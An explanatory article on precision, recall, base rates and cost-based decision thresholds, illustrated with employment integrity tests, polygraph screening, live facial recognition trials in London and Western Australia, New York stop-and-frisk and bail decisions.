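# Precision and Recall When False Positives Harm People: Screening in Hiring, Policing and Criminal Justice

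## Precision, recall and what counts as a wrongful flag

Precision and recall measure how well a screen picks out its targets, the people or things its users want to find. Precision is the share of those picked out that are targets. Recall is the share of all targets that the screen picks out. Both terms come from the study of document retrieval. *The Relationship between Recall and Precision* (Buckland and Gey, 1994) described recall as the completeness of a search and precision as its purity. Early tests of retrieval systems had already shown that one tends to fall as the other rises.

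The same tension appears when people screen other people. Police forces match faces against watchlists, judges decide which defendants to hold before trial, juries convict or acquit, and employers filter applications, all on imperfect evidence. An irrelevant document wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, but a person wrongly singled out can lose a job, months of liberty or their reputation. In what follows, a *flag* is any decision or alert that singles a person out for a burden such as a stop, an arrest, detention, a conviction or a rejection.

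### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a police force screens 1,000 people and is looking for 100 of them. The screen flags 180 people. Ninety of these are wanted, and they are the *true positives*. The other 90 are not wanted, and they are the *false positives*, or wrongful flags. The 10 wanted people who are not flagged are the *false negatives*, or misses. The remaining 810 people, who are neither wanted nor flagged, are the *true negatives*.

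Now suppose the force makes the same system stricter, so that it flags only 66 people, 60 of them correctly. Wrongful flags drop from 90 to 6, but misses rise from 10 to 40. The table gives the basic measures for both settings, where TP, FP, FN and TN are the counts of the four outcomes.

| Measure | Formula | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 of 180 = 50% | 60 of 66 = 91% |
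| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 of 100 = 90% | 60 of 100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 90 of 900 = 10% | 6 of 900 = 0.7% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone screened | 100 of 1,000 = 10% | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |

The *base rate* describes the population, so it is the same in both columns. The other three measures depend on how strict the screen is.

Most confusion about these figures comes from mixing up their denominators. Precision is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, while the false positive rate is the share of people not sought who were flagged anyway. In the lenient setting above, half the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is 10%, which is easily misread as one wrong flag in ten. The gap between the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong widens as the people sought become rarer.

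Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide for the same reason. The lenient screen gets 900 of the 1,000 people right, but so would a screen that flagged nobody. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes the opposite case, in which 90% of incoming email is spam and a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through. Google's introductory machine learning course advises against relying on accuracy when one class is rare or when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Both conditions usually hold in screening for crime.

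### Scores and thresholds

Most screening systems give each person a score rather than a yes or no. Somebody then chooses a *threshold*, and the system flags everyone whose score is at or above it. The strict and lenient settings in the example are two thresholds on the same set of scores.

A score is *calibrated* if it matches observed frequency, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out to be positives. A face-matching score usually isn't calibrated. It measures how alike two images are, and a similarity of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that they show the same person. Good performance at one threshold doesn't prove that a score is calibrated either. *Evaluation Metrics* (Bhaskhar, 2022), a set of slides for a Stanford course, compares two models that had the same precision (87%) and recall (85%) at a threshold of 0.5. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap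 between the predicted probability and what happened, were 0.099 and 0.163 (lower is better). The two models classified cases equally well at that threshold, but the second model's scores were a worse guide to how likely each case was to be positive.

Raising the threshold can never raise recall, the share of the people sought who are flagged. *Precision-Recall*, a page in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, explains that the denominator, the number of people sought, does not depend on the threshold. A stricter threshold can only remove people from the flagged group, so the numerator, the number of people correctly flagged, either falls or stays the same.

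Precision comes with no such guarantee, because both its numerator and its denominator change. It rises only if wanted people make up a smaller share of those the system stops flagging than of everyone it flagged before. In the police example, moving from the lenient to the strict threshold stops 114 people from being flagged, 30 of whom are wanted. That is 26%, against 50% of everyone flagged before the change, so precision rises. If the share had been above 50%, precision would have fallen. Buckland and Gey state the same condition for a widening search, where precision holds up only if the newly retrieved documents include at least as high a share of relevant ones as those already retrieved.

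Bhaskhar gives a small example in which raising the threshold lowers precision. A model scores 20 items, 10 of which are positives. At a threshold of 0.45 it flags 11 items, 9 of them correctly, for a precision of 82% and a recall of 90%. At 0.65 it flags 7 items, 5 of them correctly, and precision falls to 71% and recall to 50%. Precision falls because the four items no longer flagged are all positives, while two negatives with higher scores are still flagged. Raising the threshold to 0.70 removes one of those negatives, and precision rises to 83%.

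Reversals like this occur when a stretch of higher scores contains fewer positives than a stretch of lower ones, which can happen by chance in a sample of twenty. They disappear in a large population with a calibrated score, because precision is then the average score of the people flagged, and dropping the lowest scorers cannot lower that average. Real systems fall between these cases, and *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) notes that the curve of precision against recall need not slope steadily in one direction. An agency that tightens its threshold to protect innocent people should therefore check that precision has improved.

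A vendor who quotes only precision or only recall tells the buyer very little, because a screen can score 100% on one and poorly on the other. A screen that flags everyone has a recall of 100%, but its precision equals the base rate, a result that *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives formally. Jesse Dunietz makes the same point about border control in Nautilus' *Politicians Need to Understand This Computer Science Concept Better* (2016), noting that a country can keep out every foreign terrorist by letting nobody in. A screen that flags only the highest scorer has a precision of 100% if that person is rightly flagged, but in the example of 1,000 people its recall would be 1%.

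### What "positive" means

The formulas don't specify which people count as positives. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the positive class as whatever the test is for, and acknowledges that the word confuses people, since a positive result is often bad news, as in a test for tumours. The usage is settled in medicine but not in hiring, because an employer can describe the same filter as a search for good workers or for bad ones.

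The US Employment Service used an aptitude test to refer job seekers to employers. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, part of a National Academies review of the test, uses a study of 136 employed carpenters as an illustration. The carpenters took the test, and their supervisors rated their work. By the cutoffs chosen for the illustration, 87 were good workers and 49 were poor ones, and 82 passed the test while 54 failed. Nineteen of those who failed were good workers.

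If the test is a search for good carpenters, the 19 good carpenters who failed are false negatives. Precision is 83% (68 of the 82 who passed were good) and recall is 78% (68 of the 87 good carpenters passed). If the test is a search for poor carpenters, the same 19 are false positives. Precision is then 65% (35 of the 54 who failed were poor) and recall is 71% (35 of the 49 poor carpenters failed). The carpenters' scores and ratings are the same in both cases. An employer who reports only the 83% does not disclose how often a rejection would have been deserved, which is the figure a rejected applicant would ask for.

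The choice of denominator matters just as much once the labels are fixed. The National Academies committee split the carpenters by race. Among those who failed the test, 11 of 22 white carpenters (50%) and 8 of 32 Black carpenters (25%) were good workers, so failing was a more reliable sign of poor work among Black carpenters. But among the good workers, 11 of 71 white carpenters (15%) and 8 of 16 Black carpenters (50%) failed, so a good Black carpenter was more than three times as likely to be turned away. Both comparisons count the same 19 good workers who failed. The numbers are small and supervisors' ratings are fallible, so the study is better evidence of how the denominator affects a comparison than of how the test performs for carpenters.

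From here on, the positive is the person who would bear the burden. In hiring, a rejected applicant has been flagged, a qualified applicant who is rejected is a wrongful flag, and an unsuitable one who gets the job is a miss. Some sources use the opposite labels. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question?*, for instance, defines the positive as a student who will graduate, so a capable student whom the university turns away is a false negative. Here, that student is a wrongful flag.

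The convention is used so that "positive" refers to the person who can be hurt by being flagged. *Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing models for bias, separates punitive interventions from assistive ones. Extra help does no harm to someone who did not need it, so for assistive programmes the auditor should look at the people missed. Punitive interventions harm the people wrongly flagged, so the auditor should look at the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong (100% minus precision).

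Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers give to applicants to screen out likely thieves. *“Integrity Testing” for Personnel Selection* (1993) uses the term this way, counting as false positives the applicants whom a test marks as potential thieves when they are not. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence on such tests in *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990). In one of the studies it examined, 3,790 people took a test and were hired regardless of their results. Of these, 2,220 had failed. Management later caught 91 employees in some form of theft, 75 of whom had failed the test. Recall was therefore 82%, but precision was 3.4%. The false positive rate was 58%, since 2,145 of the 3,699 people not caught stealing had failed.

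Those last two figures probably make the test look worse than it was. Undetected thieves count as honest in the data, so some of the 2,145 apparent wrongful flags may have been correct. Recall could be too high or too low, depending on whether the undetected thieves had mostly passed or mostly failed the test. But the test's publisher ran the study, and OTA judged the research as a whole too weak to show that such tests reliably predict dishonesty at work.

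### Who bears each error

| Setting | Person sought | Flag | Who bears a wrongful flag | Who bears a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police stop | Someone wanted, or carrying a weapon or contraband | Stop, search or arrest | The person stopped | Victims of any later offence |
| Bail hearing | A defendant who would skip court or commit a crime if released | Detention before trial | The defendant, and often dependants and an employer | Victims of any new crime, and the court whose case stalls |
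| Criminal trial | The person who committed the offence | Conviction | The innocent person convicted, and their family | The victim, and anyone the offender harms next |
| Job application | An applicant who would do the job badly or dishonestly | Rejection | The rejected applicant, and the employer who loses a good worker | The employer, colleagues and customers |

A flag is "wrongful" here if the flagged person is not someone the screen is meant to find, even if the flag was lawful. If an officer has lawful grounds to search a man who turns out to be carrying nothing, the search is still a wrongful flag. At a bail hearing the question is what the defendant would do if released, so a defendant who would have returned to court and committed no crime in the meantime is wrongly detained in this sense, even if he is later rightly convicted.

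Wrongful flags and misses usually harm different people. A wrongful flag first harms someone the decision-maker can identify, because that person was stopped, charged or turned down. The harm from a miss falls mostly on people who have no part in the decision and whom nobody could have named in advance. Trials are a partial exception, because when a jury convicts someone for a crime another person committed, the real offender may stay free, and the public then suffers the harm of a miss in addition to the injustice to the defendant.

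The same person can also be wrongly flagged repeatedly. OTA pointed out that if integrity tests give a person much the same score each time, as their publishers maintained, an honest applicant who fails once is likely to fail again at other employers. Interviews and letters of reference also produce errors, but are less likely to produce the same error about the same person every time. A single employer's precision figure does not show this problem because it counts rejections, not how many times each person has been rejected.

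Most justice systems take no explicit position on whether false positives or false negatives are worse, or by how much, according to *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020). One of the validation studies it cites, of a risk assessment for young offenders in Hennepin County, Minnesota, does not mention either type of error.

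## Why rare targets can make most flags false

The police force in the earlier example was looking for 100 people in a crowd of 1,000, a base rate of 10%. In most real screening, the targets are much rarer, such as a wanted person among thousands of shoppers or a spy among the staff of a government laboratory. A screen with error rates that seem low can then be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

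### How precision follows from the base rate

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. A share b of the people screened are targets, and the screen flags r of those, so correct flags make up r × b of the population. The remaining 1 − b are not targets, and the screen flags f of them, so wrongful flags make up f × (1 − b). This gives:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

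This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability based on evidence, which here is a flag. The table applies it to 100,000 people, with recall held at 90% and the false positive rate at 10%.

| Base rate | People sought | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

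The number of correct flags falls a hundredfold across the rows, while the number of wrongful flags hardly changes because most of the people screened in every row are not targets.

The same formula can be written as a ratio:

correct flags / wrongful flags = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The first factor describes the population and the second describes the screen. More than half of flags are correct only if the false positive rate f is below r × b / (1 − b), which is very close to recall times the base rate when targets are rare. In the last row of the table, f would have to be below 0.09%, but it is 10%.

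A flag in that last row still raises the chance that someone is a target from 0.1% to 0.9%. That might justify a second look at a file, but it would hardly justify an arrest.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A US National Research Council committee worked through a case like this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests for staff at the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest employee 90% of the time. This was a generous assumption, by the committee's own reading of the research. The committee then considered two settings for the test.

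| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare most honest employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the stricter setting, 1,559 fewer honest employees fail and six more spies pass. Even so, 39 of the 41 people who fail are honest. The committee concluded that neither setting was acceptable for screening employees.

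There are 999 honest employees for every spy, so recall would have to be 999 times the false positive rate for half the people who fail the test to be spies. Recall is only 5 times the false positive rate at the first setting and about 51 times at the second.

### Coincidences in a large population

People often conclude from figures like these that any mass screening must produce mostly false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument for systems that track many things about each person, such as places visited, payments and calls.

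Suppose a system monitors 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on each. The probability that this person matches 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35, but a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 will flag far more innocent people. An innocent person matches five attributes on average by chance, and the probability of matching at least 15 is 0.0226% under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. In a city of a million innocent people, that produces about 226 false alerts.

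Small changes to such a system can have a large effect on the number of false alerts. If it monitored 2,000 attributes and kept the threshold at 15, an innocent person would match ten on average, and the same calculation gives roughly 83,000 false alerts per million people. Raising the threshold to 24 would bring the number back below 226. But the system would then miss any target who matched fewer than 24 attributes, and Pollanen's model does not count misses.

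Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person. In the first example this happens quickly, since one false alert is expected for every 4,400 or so people screened. But a system can be unreliable in this sense even when most of its flags are correct. Doubling a crowd doubles the expected number of false alerts, but if the share of targets stays the same, it also doubles the expected number of correct ones, so precision doesn't change. Pollanen also shows that precision collapses when expected false alerts far outnumber expected correct ones. A growing population causes this only if the number of targets doesn't grow in proportion, as would happen if the laboratories hired another 10,000 people and none of them were spies.

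### Live face recognition in London

Live face recognition is a good test of the claim because it scans very large crowds for very few people. Cameras in a public place capture passing faces, and software compares each face with a watchlist of photographs and alerts an officer when a match is close enough. Searches of stored police photographs raise different problems.

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, scanned 3,147,436 faces between September 2024 and September 2025. Its facial recognition system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each.

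The Met describes this as a false alert rate of 0.0003%. The denominator is every face scanned, so the figure is in effect the false positive rate. It gives a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged, which was about 1 in 315,000. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the share of alerts that were false, which was 0.48%, or 1 in 208. That is about 1,500 times the false alert rate but still low, and it corresponds to a precision of 99.5%.

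So false alerts did not overwhelm the officers, even though the targets were rarer than the spies in the polygraph example. Correct alerts came to about 0.066% of faces, or one in 1,500, and the false positive rate was about 200 times lower than that share. If the false positive rate had been 0.1%, which sounds low, the same crowds would have produced about 3,100 false alerts, and precision would have been around 40%.

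More recent figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. They add up to 2,878 alerts from about 4.65 million faces, and 17 of the alerts (0.59%) were confirmed as false. About 60 more are marked as true but unconfirmed or left unclassified. Even if all of these were false, the false share would be under 3%.

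The South West Londoner reports that 87.5% of the Met's alerts were false in 2020, against 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure could come from as few as eight alerts, so it is a rough guide at best. If it is accurate, the ratio of correct to false alerts rose more than a thousandfold. Recall is unlikely to have risen nearly that much, so most of the improvement must have come from fewer false matches, more wanted people passing the cameras, or both.

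The 99.5% precision also depends on what the force counts as correct. An alert is true if the person is the one in the watchlist photograph, whether or not there is a reason to arrest them. According to Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, the 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests, or 46%. The watchlist includes people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers stop to check that they are obeying court orders. If only people who should be arrested count as true positives, precision was probably closer to 46% than to 99.5%. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, similarly objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

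Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. The Met said, according to the BBC, that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Significance depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned. Black people made up about 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census. If they made up the same share of the faces scanned, eight or more of ten wrongly flagged people would be Black by chance about four times in a million. By the usual 5% test, chance is a plausible explanation only if at least 44% of the people scanned were Black.

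No London borough's population has that share, although the crowd in front of a camera may differ from local residents. More than half of the deployments were in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the city average, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). A watchlist with a disproportionate number of photographs of Black people would also give Black passers-by more chances of a mistaken match, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Ten cases are too few to distinguish these explanations from a fault in the software.

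### The same false alert rate with no correct alerts

British Transport Police, which covers the railways, had a very different result when it ran live face recognition at London stations from February to July 2026. By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By the end of the six months, the trial had cost about £320,000 and scanned over 500,000 faces without another alert, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) and other reports.

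The Met ran a trial of similar size in Croydon, south London, with cameras fixed to street furniture instead of vans. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 people scanned and, again, one false alert. But this trial led to more than 170 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

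| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,067 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.48% |
| Croydon, Oct 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | at least 170 | 1 | 2.1 | under 0.6% |
| Railway stations, Feb to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | under 2 | 100% |

The railway trial had no more false alerts per face than either of the other two trials, but it failed completely on precision. An agency that published only the per-face rate would make the three trials look alike.

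Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* cautions that the Met has not released the full evaluation behind the Croydon figures. The force's deployment list offers some support for them, though it also comes from the Met. The list shows 12 sessions in North End, Croydon, between January and March 2026, with 161 alerts, one of them confirmed as false.

A single alert is very weak evidence about precision in general. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) records a session at the port of Holyhead in Wales with one alert from 450 faces, which was correct, giving a precision of 100%. The absence of correct alerts at the stations is much stronger evidence, because at the Met's rate of 1 in 1,500, 500,000 faces would have produced about 330 correct alerts. With none, the true rate of correct alerts is unlikely to be above about 1 in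 170,000.

### What the watchlist, the place and the threshold contribute

Part of the difference comes from the watchlists. The Met's watchlists held between about 15,000 and 19,000 people during 2026. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes a typical list as several hundred to a few thousand entries. The force also limited the trial to people linked to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault.

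A shorter list should reduce both correct and false alerts, because there are fewer people to find and fewer photographs to confuse a passer-by with. A list one tenth as long as the Met's would still have given about 33 correct alerts at the stations if the people on it were as likely to walk past. The length of the list therefore cannot explain why there were zero correct alerts, but the choice of people on it might, if those wanted for serious offences seldom passed those cameras.

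Location makes a large difference even when watchlists are similar. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows 8 alerts from 7,397 faces in Manchester city centre on 5 January and 2 from 12,113 at the airport nine days later. The two watchlists had about 9,300 and 9,200 entries. In London, with the same threshold and nearly the same watchlists, a session in Wood Green in September produced 15 alerts from an estimated 4,324 faces, while one in Leicester Square in August produced 1 from 28,189. These are extreme cases from a long list, but they show that the base rate varies within London and that a force partly determines it by choosing where to deploy.

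The threshold is harder to judge. The Met used 0.64 at every deployment in 2026. British Transport Police told a local reporter that it had set "a deliberately high threshold to prioritise accuracy" (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). That setting may have prevented some correct alerts. The force also warns in its policy that crowded scenes can make the system miss more people or give more false alerts.

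So the result could mean that nobody on the list walked past, or that some did and the system missed them. Officers on the same operations made 13 arrests without help from the cameras, and four of those people were wanted by other forces. Wanted people evidently used the stations, but they may not have been on the railway force's list. The force could separate the two explanations by putting volunteers' photographs on a test list, having the volunteers walk past the cameras, and counting how many the system recognises.

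Fraser Sampson, formerly the UK's commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, says that the purpose of the screen also matters. A shop that wants to deter thieves succeeds if none come in, while police who want to catch people succeed only if they catch them (Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). An empty alert log could therefore be a sign of success for the shop. The railway trial aimed to find offenders, so its empty log means that half a million people had their faces scanned for no direct result.

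The choice of denominator is also disputed in Western Australia, where police finished a five-month trial at the end of October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports 1,380,882 scans, 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. Police put the error rate at 0.00065% of scans, but Civil Liberties Australia disputes the method. Alerts also led officers to 146 registered sex offenders and 10 people who needed a welfare check. If these and the arrests all came from separate correct alerts, there were 278 correct alerts, and about 3% of all alerts were wrong. Precision would still be high, but the share of wrong alerts would be nearly 5,000 times the published rate. None of the nine people wrongly flagged was arrested, but all of them had an encounter with the police.

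### Stopping fewer people and finding most of the weapons

New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which officers stopped and often searched pedestrians, shows how much precision an agency can gain by flagging fewer people. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Goel, Rao and Shroff analysed records of about three million stops over five years, concentrating on those in which the officer suspected the person of carrying an illegal weapon. Officers found such a weapon in roughly 3% of these stops, so about 97% were wrongful flags in the sense used here.

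The researchers built a statistical model that used what the officer could have known before a stop, including the place, the time and the recorded reasons for suspicion, to estimate the chance of finding a weapon. They fitted it to earlier stops and tested it on later ones. In more than 40% of the stops, the estimated chance was below 1%. The researchers took this as a sign that officers often lacked the "reasonable suspicion" that the law requires. Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented in these stops.

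Ranking the stops from most to least likely to turn up a weapon gives a precision-recall curve. Recall here is the share of the weapons found in all the stops that officers would still have found if they had made only the highest-ranked ones.

| Stops carried out | Weapons recovered (recall) | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 3% |
| Most promising 58% | 90% | 5% |
| Most promising 6% | about 50% | 25% |

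The precision figures follow from the other two columns. If 6% of the stops yield half of the weapons, their success rate is about eight times the average. The police could have skipped 94% of the stops and still found about half the weapons. Finding 90% of the weapons would have meant stopping nearly ten times as many people as finding half, and finding the last tenth took 42% of all the stops.

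A simple points score based on three of the recorded reasons, such as a suspicious object or a bulge in the clothing, performed nearly as well as the full model. Officers could have calculated it without a computer.

The curve covers only people whom officers chose to stop, so it cannot show how many armed people they did not stop. It also leaves out any deterrent effect of stops, which might shrink if stops became rare. And officers recorded their reasons after the stop, when they knew whether they had found a weapon. If that knowledge influenced what they wrote, the model would appear more accurate on these records than it would be on the street.

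## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

The New York figures show that a police chief could make a few stops and find half of the weapons, or make many more and find nearly all of them. The choice depends on how bad a wrongful stop is compared with a missed weapon, which the figures don't measure. Once somebody puts a number on that comparison, a short calculation gives the threshold.

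### The rule and its derivation

Suppose a calibrated score puts the probability that a person is a target at p. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful flag and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

If the screen flags the person, the flag is wrongful with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the screen leaves the person alone, it misses a target with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging costs no more than leaving the person alone when:

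(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the model is calibrated and a wrongful flag is k times as bad as a miss, the best threshold is k / (k + 1), which is the wrongful flag's share of the two costs combined. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states this result as a theorem.

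The table also applies each ratio to the police screen from the opening example, which produces 90 wrongful flags and 10 misses at the lenient setting, and 6 wrongful flags and 40 misses at the strict one. One miss counts as one unit of cost.

| Cost ratio (wrongful flag to miss) | Threshold | Total cost, lenient setting | Total cost, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 19 | 40.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 46 |
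| 4 | 0.80 | 370 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 910 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 9,010 | 640 |

The strict setting is cheaper unless a miss is more than 2.8 times as bad as a wrongful flag.

The rule also works in reverse, because a threshold t implies that a false positive is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. The New York stops with less than a 1% chance of finding a weapon were worth making only if a missed weapon was more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful stop. A defender of the programme could argue for that ratio, since a gun can kill and a stop may be brief, but would have to do so openly.

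Medicine has similar unexplained figures. US guidelines recommend preventive treatment for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%, which implies that a missed case is about 58 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for the 1.7% threshold in the guideline's documentation (*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, 2026).

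The threshold is a minimum for each person, whereas precision is an average over everyone flagged. Suppose a screen flags 50 people who each have a 0.99 probability of being correctly flagged, and 50 who each have a probability of 0.83. Its precision is 91%, which seems to meet the threshold for a cost ratio of 10, but half the people it flags fall below that threshold.

### Giving correct decisions a value

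A correct flag is rarely free. Detention harms even a defendant who would have committed a crime if released, and the public pays for the cell. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer dealt with the same problem in 1975, because treatment can have side effects in sick patients as well as healthy ones. Their model, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it, gives a value to each of the four outcomes and reduces them to two differences. In the terms used here, they are:

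- H, the harm of flagging someone who is not a target, compared with leaving that person alone
- B, the benefit of flagging a target, compared with missing that person

Substituting H for C_FP and B for C_FN in the earlier derivation gives a threshold of H / (H + B).

Suppose that wrongly detaining a defendant costs 10 units and that releasing one who goes on to commit a crime also costs 10. If rightful detention cost nothing, the threshold would be 0.50. If rightful detention costs 5, then B is 10 − 5 = 5 and the threshold rises to 10/15, or 0.67. If it costs more than 10, B is negative, and the court should detain nobody, however high the risk.

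Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same formula for machine learning and warned against measuring costs from different baselines. A published set of German credit data assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, 5 to lending to one who defaults, and 0 to both correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, while a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default loses it 5. A bank with one customer of each of the four kinds therefore loses 4, and a bank with four repaid loans gains 4. The difference is 8, but it is only 6 under the published costs. Both sets of figures give the same threshold for refusal, a one-in-six chance of default, because H and B are the same in both. The error matters when the totals are used to compare lenders with different applicants.

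Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the values. In a bail decision, the cost of a miss should be the harm done by a defendant who commits a crime. If a court instead used the average harm done by everyone it releases, most of whom do no harm, it would count their low risk twice and set the threshold too high.

### Where the base rate comes in

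The rule does not include the base rate because a calibrated probability already accounts for the rarity of targets, which made nearly every flag wrong in the polygraph example. If one person in 1,000 is a target, very few people will have a calibrated score of 0.91, but 91% of those who do will be targets. Rarity affects how many people reach the threshold but not where the threshold should be.

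Scores that measure only the strength of the evidence, such as the similarity of two faces, do need the base rate. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give a form of the rule that suits them. With b as the base rate and k as the cost ratio, the screen should flag a score when:

b / (1 − b) × (frequency of the score among targets / frequency among everyone else) ≥ k

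With a cost ratio of 10 and a base rate of 10%, the score must be at least 90 times as common among targets as among other people. With a base rate of 0.1%, it must be at least 9,990 times as common. An agency that uses the same similarity threshold for both populations in effect applies two very different cost ratios.

A calibrated probability can also be wrong when an agency uses it on a new population. Elkan shows how to correct it, assuming that targets are similar in both populations and so are non-targets. The correction multiplies the odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose developers calibrated a score where 10% of people were targets, and an agency uses it where 1% are. A score of 0.91 meant odds of 10 to 1 in the original population, but in the new one the odds are about 0.91 to 1. That is a probability of 48%, so the person is slightly more likely than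 not to be innocent. To keep a cost ratio of 10, the agency would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected score to 0.99.

Some scores are miscalibrated from the start. Naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan advises finding the right threshold empirically. For a cost ratio of 10, an agency would look for the score at which 91% of people have turned out to be targets, even if that score isn't 0.91.

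### Accuracy and F-scores

Developers often choose a threshold, or a model, by maximising a single summary score. Each score implies a cost ratio, which its users may not have chosen. Maximising accuracy, for example, treats the two errors as equally bad. In sentencing, as Flores and colleagues point out, this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

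The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The F-beta score generalises it so that users can favour one or the other:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, rewrites the formula in terms of errors:

1 − F-beta = (β² × misses + wrongful flags) / (β² × targets + people flagged)

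The numerator is a total cost in which a miss counts β² times as much as a wrongful flag. The denominator grows with the number of people flagged, so when two screens have the same total cost, the one that flags more people scores higher, even if more of its flags are wrong. Suppose one screen misses 40 of 100 targets and makes no wrongful flags, while another misses 10 and makes 30 wrongful flags. Each makes 40 errors, but the first has an F1 of 0.75 and the second an F1 of 0.82.

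Lipton and colleagues prove that with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the screen can achieve, so it never exceeds 0.5 and falls as the screen gets worse. For F-beta, the threshold is the best achievable score divided by 1 + β², so it cannot exceed 1 / (1 + β²), the ceiling stated in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019). The table shows the effect for a screen whose best score is 0.6.

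| β | Apparent cost ratio (wrongful flag to miss) | Highest possible threshold | Threshold if the best score is 0.6 | Cost ratio that this threshold implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

Setting β to 0.5 produces a threshold that weights wrongful flags slightly less than misses, even if the developer chose that value to weight them four times as much. Lipton and colleagues also prove that when a score carries no information, maximising F1 means flagging everyone. The cost rule would give everyone the base rate as their probability, and would flag nobody if targets were rare and wrongful flags were the worse error.

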